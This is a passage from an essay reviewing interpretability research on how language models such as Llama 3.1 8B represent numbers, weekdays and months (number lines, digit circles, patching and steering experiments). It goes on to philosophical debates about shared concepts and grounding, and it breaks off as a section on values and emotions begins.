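The best-known dispute about number lines in models, over whether the spacing is even or logarithmic, is partly a misunderstanding. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained their probes to recover $\log_2 x$, because their numbers had from two to ten digits. "Linear" describes the probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Other researchers often cite the paper as evidence of even spacing, in contrast to the logarithmic spacing in *Number Representations in LLMs*, but the probes' success in recovering logarithms favours a logarithmic line, if anything.

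*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* states that the probes worked better with linear targets than with logarithmic ones, which doesn't match Zhu and colleagues' description. It proposes that linear probe results are compatible with a logarithmic layout because probes test whether a number can be recovered locally, while distances between activations test the overall shape. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so 105 is 51% of the way from 100 to 110 on a logarithmic scale. The curve is obvious over a long range, where 50 is 85% of the way from 1 to 100.

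A probe picks one direction out of thousands, and the same activations can be evenly spaced along one direction and compressed along another. The direction it finds may account for little of the overall geometry. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed numbers from embeddings almost perfectly, although the principal components explained less than 40% of the variation.

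The two studies that found compression measured how models compress rough size, and neither was likely to detect a code for the units digit. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* used only multiples of ten above 15, and these all fall at the same point on each circle with a period of 2, 5 or 10. *Number Representations in LLMs* calculated spacing from averages over clusters of neighbouring numbers, which largely cancels out the same circles.

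Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that models use both kinds of code. While Mistral 7B added 5678 and 1234, they replaced the activation at one digit with its counterpart from 9999. Doing this at the 7 produced 6932, the sum of 5698 and 1234. The activation there contains information about the whole number so far, 567, yet replacing it changed only one digit. In another test, they pushed activations in the direction that their probe associated with larger numbers. The answer increased up to 73% of the time, counting increases of any size. Changing a digit gives much finer control over the answer than pushing along a line.

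### People use tens and units too

People don't seem to treat two-digit numbers as single points on a line, so a digit code wouldn't clearly distinguish a model from people. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* describes experiments from 2001 in which Nuerk, Weger and Willmes had people compare pairs such as 42 and 57, or 47 and 62. The numbers in both pairs are 15 apart. People were faster and more accurate when the larger number also had the larger units digit, as in 42 and 57. In 47 and 62 the digits conflict, because 6 is larger than 4 but 2 is smaller than 7. A single number line doesn't predict this difference, because the researchers matched the two kinds of pair for both ordinary and logarithmic distance.

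*Age-related effects in magnitude and place-value processing* reports the same effect for longer numbers, alongside the usual distance effect. *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies* describes a recent account in which people process the whole number and its separate digits in parallel. According to *Cognitive control in number processing*, the conflict between tens and units has a larger effect when more of the other pairs share a tens digit, as 53 and 58 do, because people then have to pay more attention to the units.

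The words for numbers also affect how people compare them. In French, 72 is *soixante-douze*, or "sixty-twelve". In *When Numbers Whisper Their Names*, Janssen, Knops and colleagues (2026) had 60 French speakers compare numbers written in digits. They found the usual conflict between tens and units and a similar one between the parts of the number words.

So models are fairly similar to people in combining a number's rough size with its separate digits, and in being influenced by notation and context. The circles are harder to match to human behavior, because the human effect depends on 7 being larger than 2, but on a circle 9 is next to 0 and no digit is larger than any other. Nothing in these experiments suggests that people have a component that repeats every five numbers, either.

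The jumps may have a human counterpart. Cacioli cites a 1981 finding by Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu that reaction times change abruptly at the boundaries between decades, but he tested models only at 10 and 100, where the number of digits changes. Testing 29 and 30 would show whether a change of tens digit is enough to cause a jump. Another useful test would compare models' confidence on pairs like 42 and 57 with their confidence on pairs like 47 and 62.

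### How much of the number line is left

The prediction that models keep numbers roughly in order of size holds best for small numbers. Cacioli's set from 4 to 20 tests this fairly because it includes pairs such as 4 and 14, which a circle with a period of 10 would place close together. Logarithmic distance alone still matched the arrangement fairly well, with each model's best rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.93. For numbers from 70 to 130, the best correlations were only 0.14 to 0.44. Some of that drop is expected because the larger numbers span a shorter logarithmic distance, since 130 is less than twice 70 while 20 is five times 4.

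The evidence for compression is good over wide ranges, such as 1 to 1,000, but rank correlations can't establish it between neighbouring numbers. A reader could have predicted the rough order and the crowding of large numbers from the textbook number line alone, and might have predicted a digit code by also knowing about tens and units. The human experiments gave no reason to expect circles, which seem to matter more than the line when a model has to add numbers exactly.

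## Do models compute with the circles found in them?

Someone who pictures the year as a clock face can find the month six months after August by going halfway round. A language model whose activations for the months form a ring could find it by rotating a point around that ring. But the ring might play no part in the answer, or might only record which month the question named. A plot of the activations looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the answer.

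### Moving Monday

Engels and colleagues found the circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 by sorting features from a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters and looking through about half of them. They also scored every cluster on how hard its shape was to split into simpler parts. Weekdays ranked 9th and months 28th, so the circles stand out even on a score that uses no information about calendars. In Mistral 7B, the word "winter" fell between December and January.

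The test of whether models use the circles had 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each pairing of a weekday with an interval from one to seven days, and 144 similar prompts for months. The table shows how many each model got right.

| | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

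GPT-2 has both circles but did no better than guessing, so they don't enable it to count forward through the week. They may help it with something else, such as predicting which words tend to follow "Friday".

Engels and colleagues moved Monday's point to another day's place on the circle in Mistral and Llama, which were good enough at the tasks for this test. In early layers, the move shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the model's whole activation for "Monday". They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. They concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

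That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. The experiment changed the activation at the word "Monday", in layers before the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. The result shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but not what it does with the day afterwards. Seven points in a jumbled order could have given the same result, as long as the model could tell them apart.

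### What rotation would look like

Some small networks do calculate by rotation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one trained only on modular addition, the kind of sum in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. For months, each step is 30°, so August is at 240° and six months is a turn of 180°:

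$$240^\circ + 180^\circ = 420^\circ = 360^\circ + 60^\circ$$

The result is the same point as 60°, which is February. A network can do this with the standard formula

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and its counterpart for sines. A single circle gives a blurry answer, because the neighbours of the right number also score highly, so the network uses several circles that turn at different speeds.

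A model that worked this way would have no extra difficulty with questions that run past December. It would also have no separate representation of 14, because 14 and 2 are the same point on a twelve-month circle. Both predictions were wrong for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Fourteen, then February

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums such as "6+8=". They found that the model answers the month question by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

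They first located where the addition happens. For each kind of question, they searched the activations for a small set of directions that carried one piece of information, such as the starting month, so that they could swap in another month without changing anything else. At the last token, just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the interval separately. Just after that block, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but they could swap the answer. The same change occurred across this block for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, which suggested that all four might share a method.

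To check, Feucht and colleagues patched activations between plain sums and month questions. Putting the result of "6+8=" into a month question should produce February if Llama represents the answer as 14 at that stage. At layer 18, this worked about as often as Llama answers ordinary month questions correctly. Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, made Llama answer 14. Across all the month questions, patches in this direction produced the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. They suggest that the extra 100 appears because month questions never involve the hundreds digit, so Llama may not represent it.

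The second experiment is the better evidence against rotation. Questions with the same answer but different sums (3 and 15 both mean March) gave different numbers when patched into a plain addition problem. On a twelve-month circle, 3 and 15 are the same point, so they would have given the same number.

Llama's mistakes also fit the two-stage account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was higher. Twenty months after October, for example, is 10 + 20 = 30, which is June. When Llama got such a question wrong, patching into a plain sum still produced the right total 63% of the time. So the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the total into a month.

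That 55% partly reflects very long intervals, since the questions went up to 24 months. Accuracy was 68% for sums just beyond 12 and 31% for sums beyond 24. With intervals of up to twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% in this study. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reports 95% for the same model, using the "calendar math" prompt from Engels and colleagues and counting only the model's scores for the twelve months. Llama seems to have real difficulty with sums that pass December, but the size of that difficulty may depend on the prompt and the scoring.

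### Circles of the wrong size

Llama does the addition with the same circles it uses for ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to find components that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, then applied the same probes to the questions about months, weekdays and hours. The components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared clearly in all three, even though months repeat every 12, weekdays every 7 and hours every 24.

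These components affect the answer. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 (4 + 3), so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. These changes worked well on average over many questions, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the method largely failed on some individual questions, including "three months after January". They take this to mean that the circles at layer 18 don't fully determine what the later layers do.

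The calculation depends largely on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's feed-forward block, which Feucht and colleagues found write to the directions carrying the sum. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the block's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Calculations with months used 16 of the 28, and those with weekdays used 15. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them some of the probability moved from the right month to the neighbouring ones.

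Probes could still find the ring of months at the word "August" throughout the model. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they couldn't reliably find a ring until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had begun to form. In Llama, then, months seem to enter and leave the calculation as a ring.

The weekday experiments are weaker evidence for addition than the month experiments, because Feucht and colleagues picked each numbering of the days to fit the results. English speakers agree that August is month 8, but not on whether the week starts with Sunday or Monday. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while the steering results worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues admit that this is "messy" and that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. Still, the shared neurons matter for both weekdays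 and months. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forward.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Positions on the ring might still mean something even if Llama doesn't add by going round it. For example, Monday evening could lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

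Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether the ring of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B tracks time continuously, using sentences that gave a day and a clock time. Seven evenly spaced days would be about 51° apart, so on a continuous ring midnight would be about 26° from noon. The largest shift they found was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. The shifts went in the expected direction, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of about the same size.

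They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far in the direction that separates early from late, which lies outside the ring, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So Llama represents the time of day in a direction nearly at a right angle to the ring of weekdays.

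A point between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21–27% closer to the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days. This was clear for days two or three apart, but neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

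Ordinary text didn't fill the gaps between the days either. The researchers took nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in a day of the week and replaced that last word with each of the other days. All seven points usually moved together from one excerpt to the next. After the researchers subtracted this common movement, the points fell into seven clusters. Before the subtraction, the points for each day were so widely scattered that together they looked like a continuous ring.

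Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. For their other main evidence, they moved a weekday's activation steadily round the ring at layer 2 and measured the effect much later in the model. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. A small push along the ring affected Llama's later layers 3.7 times as much between days as at a day. The ratio was 6.7 for Mistral and only 1.3 for GPT-2 XL.

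The title refers to a further finding that the stable regions extend inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. This pattern is much weaker. When the researchers combined pushes in all directions, the ratios were 1.12 for Llama, 1.30 for Mistral and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL. They also caution that nobody fully understands why such stable regions exist, or whether they reliably mark the activations a model normally produces.

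It isn't very surprising that a model has seven states for something with seven names, and Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a fairer test of whether models have continuous scales. Having seven states doesn't rule out rotation either, since the second hand of many clocks moves in jumps and still goes round. The evidence against rotation comes from the patching experiments with months.

### Smooth steering near the output

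In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) seem at first to find the opposite in the same model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about adding days or months and fitted a smooth ring through its activations at layer 28 of 32. When they moved an activation along the ring from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

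They also compared the ring with the model's answers. When the right answer is Friday, Llama gives most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the answers also form a ring. Distances along the two rings correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. Finally, they chose a smooth sequence of answers and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the fitted ring fairly well, so the ring isn't just a product of how they drew the curve.

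Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer at which the activation is moved. At layer 28, little computation remains, so a small movement turns almost directly into a small change in the scores for each day. After a change at layer 2, the later layers can still pull the activation towards the nearest day. When they used the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues but moved the weekday at layer 2, the steps reappeared.

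This comparison changed both the layer and what was moved, because the layer 2 experiment moved the day named in the question and the layer 28 experiment moved the answer. But Gupta and colleagues also kept the change at layer 2 and measured its effect at successive layers, and the steps became sharper with depth, which supports their explanation. The difference in position also fits with the model switching from using the day in the question to using the answer in its middle layers. Moving the day in the question worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Moving the answer had no effect until layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues had located the addition.

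These findings therefore don't really conflict with the two-stage account, and everyone who wrote the addition paper also co-wrote the one on smooth steering. Near the output, the ring does affect the model's answers, including which wrong answers it assigns high probability. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the output directly, not the intermediate steps of a calculation. But a structure found in late layers doesn't always have much effect. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, the number line was clearest in late layers, where pushing along it had little effect on the model's comparisons.

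### Reciting, adding and picturing

People don't necessarily use a circle either. Finding the month six months after August requires counting an exact distance, so on Friedman's account most English speakers would recite "September, October, November" and so on instead of picturing the year.

People who recite the months answer "two months after December" easily but are slow on "eleven months after January". Llama, by contrast, got every question like the second one right, because the answer stays within the year, and made most of its mistakes on questions like the first, where the count runs into the next year. Its method is closer to that of the Chinese students who seem to use arithmetic for their numbered months. English month names don't contain numbers, but English speakers know the numbers and could do the same sum as Llama.

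Llama's errors resemble people's in at least one way. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a study showing that people who get the current day wrong usually name a neighbouring one, and Llama's leftover probability also goes to the neighbours. The causes could differ. A person may have lost track of a day, while Llama has similar activations for neighbouring days, probably because those days appear in similar contexts in text.

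These results seriously weaken the claim that if people and models both arrange the months in a circle, they also reason about them in the same way. If Llama reasoned by going round the year, it would have had no difficulty at December and shown no trace of the number 14. The ring is decent evidence of which months the model treats as similar, but poor evidence of how it gets from one month to another. A person's mental picture of the year has the same limitation.

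### Testing larger models

All of these experiments used models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model might have learned to rotate. The experiments on Llama suggest how to find out, at least for models whose weights are public:

| Intervention | If the model adds and converts | If the model rotates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch "six months after August" into a plain sum | Answers 14 | Answers 2, or gives no number |
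| Turn a twelve-month circle by 30° where the answer forms | Little or no effect | Answer moves by one month |
| Switch off the neurons used for plain addition | Month questions fail | Month questions still work |

The first test is the most useful because the two methods predict different numbers. The third isn't enough on its own, because a model that had memorised the answers would also pass. There are only 144 questions with intervals of up to a year, so a model could well have memorised them, and researchers should include intervals that rarely appear in text, such as 31 months.

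Researchers should also run the tests at every layer. Haim and McNamee found that in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, changing the month in the question worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the answer worked only in the last third. Both methods would produce this pattern, since any model has to process the question before it can answer. But it means an experiment confined to the last few layers would probably find a smooth ring whichever method the model used.

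Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which moves part of the calculation into the text. If a model is asked which month is six months after August and writes "8 + 6 = 14", a researcher can change the 14 to 15 and see whether the answer changes from February to March. To study the calculation in the activations, the researcher would have to make the model answer immediately.

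Chinese would be a good language for testing the messy weekday result, since its names for Monday to Saturday contain the numbers one to six. If Llama's result is messy because English has no agreed numbering for the days, the same patching experiment should give a cleaner result with questions in Chinese.

The questions should also include some that are easier to answer with a circle. Feucht and colleagues left out questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two months are. Friedman's task would be a good choice. It asks whether November is closer to April going forward or backward, which is easy to read from a circle but otherwise takes two subtractions. If a large model relied on its circle for that question and on addition for "six months after August", it would be switching methods much as Friedman thought his students did.

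## When does similar structure amount to a shared concept?

A person and a model may not share the concept of August even if the person pictures the year as a ring and the model's activations for the months form one. To add six months to August, Llama 3.1 8B first computes 14, then converts it to February. GPT-2's activations for the months also form a ring, but it can't count forward through them. Whether either model has our concept of August depends on what sharing a concept requires. Philosophers have tried to answer this by looking at how concepts relate to each other, what people do with them, and what they are about.

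### The same place among other concepts

On the structural view, two systems share a concept if it stands in the same relations to other concepts in both. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a geometric version, in which a concept is a region of a "conceptual space" whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, and distance represents dissimilarity. Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts form convex regions, meaning that anything between two examples of a concept is also an example. For instance, a shade between two reds is also red, and January, between the winter months of December and February, is also a winter month.

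Evenness doesn't work this way on a number line, since 2 and 4 are even but 3 is not. It needs its own dimension, and Qwen2.5-Math seems to give it one. In sentences about odd and even numbers, *The Representational Geometry of Number* found an angle of 88.8° between the direction separating odd from even and the direction of increasing size. This is limited evidence for a separate dimension, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The direction separating primes from other numbers was at 68.8° to the size direction, probably because the primes below 10 are smaller on average (4.25) than the composite numbers below 10 (6.75).

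The best argument for the structural view is that it explains how people can share concepts despite private differences. We can easily check whether two people both find red closer to orange than to green, even though nobody can check whether red looks the same to them. Xu and colleagues cite studies showing that people born blind understand colour concepts much as sighted people do, so even experiencing red may not be essential to having the concept. In some domains there may be little to know beyond the relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of left, which makes sense only in relation to right. Similarly, being the number 7 may just mean coming after 6 and before 8.

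### The same role in reasoning

Another group of theories ties a concept to what someone can do with it. Someone who understands "and" will conclude from "It is raining and cold" that it is raining. Someone who understands "August" knows that September comes next and can turn up for an August appointment on the right day.

GPT-2's representations of the months have the right shape, but GPT-2 can't count with them, so the right shape isn't enough for a shared concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three requirements for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. Llama's activations plausibly meet all three when it adds months. For example, when Llama reaches the right total but gives the wrong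 month, the error must lie in a later state.

It is hard to decide how much of a concept's role has to match. If every inference counts, English speakers who recite the months and Chinese students who do arithmetic with them have different concepts of August. But a table listing the answers to 144 questions would count as having the concept, just as a person does, if only the answers had to match.

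Geiger and colleagues emphasise generalisation, which offers a middle position between these extremes. In their example, a child judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. A child who succeeds with shapes and faces but fails with arrows has learned something narrower than the concept of sameness. By this standard, a table of 144 answers isn't a concept of the months, because it doesn't cover a question about 31 months from now.

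### A connection to the same thing

People can also share a concept while associating it with different things. A Norwegian associates December with snow and an Australian with the beach. A structural comparison that included words for weather would put December in opposite places for the two. Yet they can arrange to meet in December because both use the word for the same month.

This is the best reason to think that two systems share a concept only if both are connected to the same thing in the world. Conversely, two systems could have matching structures and still represent different things.

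### Twelve points that could be anything

The standard objection to relying on structure alone comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who was responding in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the external world. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that Newman appealed to a theorem of logic. For any given structure, any collection with the right number of members has some system of relations with that structure. So someone who claims only that *some* relations with a given structure exist has said little more than how many things there are.

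For example, you can assign twelve books on a shelf to the twelve months, one book per month, in 479,001,600 ways. If you call two books "neighbours" when their months are next to each other, every assignment produces a ring of books in calendar order.

The trick depends on inventing the relation afterwards. Researchers who study models specify theirs in advance, usually as distance or similarity between activations. Ignoring the starting point and the direction, twelve items can go round a ring in

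$$\frac{11!}{2} = 19{,}958{,}400$$

different orders, and only one of these is the order of the calendar. Finding that order in a model is therefore anything but trivial.

A ring of points doesn't determine what the points stand for. Twelve evenly spaced points fit the hours on a clock as well as they fit the months. Either set can be assigned to the points in 24 ways that keep neighbours together, because there are twelve starting points and two directions. The twelve notes of the Western scale also fit, in two different orders. C sits between B and C sharp in order of pitch, but between F and G on the circle of fifths, which musicians use to show which keys are closely related.

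*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* argues that we know a good deal when we know the structure of particular relations, even if we don't know which objects they relate. A ring of activations provides this kind of knowledge.

A defender of the structural view can add more relations. In Mistral, "winter" falls between December and January, and neither hours nor notes have a counterpart to winter. If enough of the vocabulary were included, perhaps only one interpretation would fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this, because indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent, and something outside the network has to determine which one suits our world.

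Small numbers are less ambiguous than months. Nine evenly spaced points on a line could represent the numbers 1 to 9 in either direction. If the spacing is logarithmic, only one direction works, because the widest gap has to be between 1 and 2. The spacing therefore identifies which end is 1, but it doesn't put that end on the left. It also doesn't prove that the points represent numbers, since nine levels of brightness could have the same spacing.

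### Mappings that fit too well

Experiments that change a model's activations can run into a version of Newman's problem. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. They then patch activations and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

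They also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough mapping, patching still had the predicted effect 100% of the time, because the complexity was in the mapping. As models trained, simpler mappings became sufficient, which suggests that the models themselves had developed the structure.

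Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which avoids the theorem but could miss nonlinear structure. Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted mapping gives control over a network, but argue that it explains little unless it also predicts behaviour in cases that weren't used to find it. The addition experiments on Llama did fairly well by this standard, because probes trained on plain sums also worked on questions about months.

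### Which match does the work?

A map is useful because its layout matches the town's and the traveller relies on that match. *Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga, 2024) describes the analogy with maps as a key motivation for the idea that minds represent things structurally. The analogy implies that a structural match counts as a representation only if the system uses it.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets two conditions for a system to exploit a structural correspondence. First, the system's processing has to be sensitive to the internal relations that match the world. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success has to depend on the match. Distances between patterns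 of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

The second condition is hard to test in language models because the world and the text often have similar structures. A ring of months matches both the calendar and the statistics of words about the year. The model might be using only the match with the statistics, in which case the match with the calendar would be a side effect.

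Williams suggests adjusting a model's activations to fit one structure or the other more closely, then seeing which change improves its performance more. This test requires a case where the two structures differ. Years would be a good choice because the curve of years in Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the world wars. If a language model's curve has similar kinks, researchers could smooth them out and see whether the model answers questions about dates better.

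A model's training determines what counts as better. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard yet. "Warsaw" would be a false answer to a question about the capital but still a good prediction of what people would write. Williams argues that success means producing probable words for a model trained only to predict text, but getting the facts right for a model also trained to give true answers.

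In 2023 Chen and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one Williams proposes, using two models' representations of cities. Moving activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and moving them closer helped slightly. This is decent evidence that the spatial arrangement matters. But Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival explanation by adjusting the activations to fit word statistics. They also scored the answers on whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text.

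### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a model's vectors could be about anything except text. They call this the vector grounding problem, after a puzzle that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about earlier AI systems. In Harnad's example, someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every unfamiliar word is defined only by other unfamiliar words. In a similar thought experiment about language models, by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts replying in place of one of them. The octopus may write sensibly about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the word to a coconut.

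"Grounding" has several meanings in this debate, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The table applies them to the word "December".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "December" and the month itself |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensations or movements | "December" and the feeling of cold |
| Relational | A word and other words | "December" and "the month after November" |
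| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding | Checking which December someone means |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of knowledge | A database entry giving its 31 days |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations, including sensations. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would richly link words to sights and movements, but it would still be learning from recordings, much as a language model learns from text. If they are right, the feeling of cold may help explain how people picture December, but not why the word refers to that month.

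Coelho Mollo and Millière's own solution requires two things. The first is a causal link, direct or indirect, that carries information about the thing represented. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard of it, and text could give a model a similar link. The second is a history in which an internal state persisted because the information it carried led to success. Training a model to give accurate answers can provide this history, since success then depends on the facts. In a 2026 summary of the paper's final version, they add more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games. The calendar also has strict rules, so months may be among the easier cases.

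Some philosophers think this demands too much. Williams notes that Anders Søgaard has used structural matches to answer the octopus argument, and on some theories a concept's meaning consists entirely of its role in reasoning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something like this for words such as "and" and "or", which don't refer to objects.

The reliance on history is also open to question. Two models with identical weights would answer every question the same way, even if one got its weights from training on facts and the other got them by chance. Yet only the first would represent anything under a theory that requires the right history. Defenders of the theory can reply that, without such a history, nothing determines what would count as a mistake by the second model.

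Others think the problem is still unsolved. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have shown how models achieve it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words can express so many different things that a speaker's intentions have to determine what they mean, and that models don't have the right kind of intentions. This objection partly misses Coelho Mollo and Millière's main claim, which is about a model's internal states. They don't think having grounded states amounts to understanding language. An activation could therefore represent August even if the model means nothing when it writes "August".

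### "Only statistics"

A model's ring of months could represent more than patterns in text, even if it comes from those patterns, because the origin of a representation doesn't determine what it represents. People also learn calendars and number words largely from language. No physical event separates 31 July from 1 August, so a child finds out that August has begun by asking someone or looking at a calendar.

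Months are a bad example for this argument. August starts when it does only because people agree on a calendar, and they maintain that agreement largely through words. So although the octopus has never encountered a coconut, the telegraph messages have exposed it to part of what makes a month August.

One version of the argument is sound. If a model's success depended on the match with word statistics and not at all on the match with the calendar, there would be little reason to say that it represents the calendar. Establishing this would take the kind of experiment Williams proposes, since knowing where the ring came from is not enough.

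Origins do matter to the separate question of whether minds and models converge independently. When two students give the same unusual answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if both copied it from the same book. A ring of months is likely if every good learner discovers the structure of the year, and equally likely if models pick it up from human writing, so finding one doesn't favor either explanation. A similar ring in a network that had never learned from text or human labels would be much better evidence of convergence.

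A common source strengthens the case for a shared concept, at least on the view that sharing a concept requires a connection to the same thing. Two children with the same teacher mean the same month by "August" partly because they learned the word from the same person. Similarly, a model's dependence on human writing makes its ring of months poor evidence of independent discovery, but it may also be what makes the ring about our months.

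### Small numbers and months

The table lists different requirements for sharing a concept and whether models that can answer simple questions about numbers and dates meet them.

| Requirement | Small numbers | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | Shared | Shared |
| Same distances | Partly shared | No single human pattern to match |
| Same answers | Mostly shared | Mostly shared |
| Same method | Unclear | Often different |
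| Connection to the same things | Depends on what numbers are | Shared, if learning from text is enough |

For small numbers, models have something like people's rough number line, but they also represent digits on circles. If sharing a concept of March required the same distances between months, a Norwegian who pictures the months in a ring and one who pictures them in a line would have different concepts of March, which seems too strict. Requiring the same method leads to a similar problem, since people use several methods.

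The last row is hard to apply to numbers because nobody has had causal contact with the number 3. People see and handle groups of three things, while a text-only model has only sentences about them. If people are connected to the number by counting real objects, such a model is at best connected to it through the people who wrote those sentences. If a number is just a position in a sequence, a model that has learned the sequence and uses it correctly has everything it needs to share the concept.

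Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's concepts could be partly "alien", tracking features of the world that don't match the ones our concepts track. Llama's use of the number 14 as an intermediate step may be a mild example.

None of the requirements in the table involves left and right. People differ in whether they link small numbers with the left, but presumably they all have the concept of three. A model could therefore share that concept without showing any SNARC effect. It could also link "small" with "left" just because programming tutorials pair them, and still lack the concept of three.

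## Do the same arguments hold for values and emotions?

Values and emotions have no order that can be checked the way the order of the months can be checked against a calendar. Psychologists have used people's ratings to arrange both in circles, and researchers have recently looked for the same circles in language models. Finding them would be more surprising than finding the months in a circle, because nobody could have worked out the order without studying people. Readers could also more easily misread the result, taking it to mean that a model shares our values.

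### Two circles made from ratings

In 1992 Shalom Schwartz published a theory of basic human values, tested in 20 countries. People rated how important different values were to them, and Schwartz looked at which ratings went together. Someone who cares a lot about power, for instance, usually cares about achievement too, and less about equality. Schwartz used a statistical technique to map the values so that those that go together were close to each other, and the map was roughly circular. Psychologists call this arrangement a circumplex. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict.

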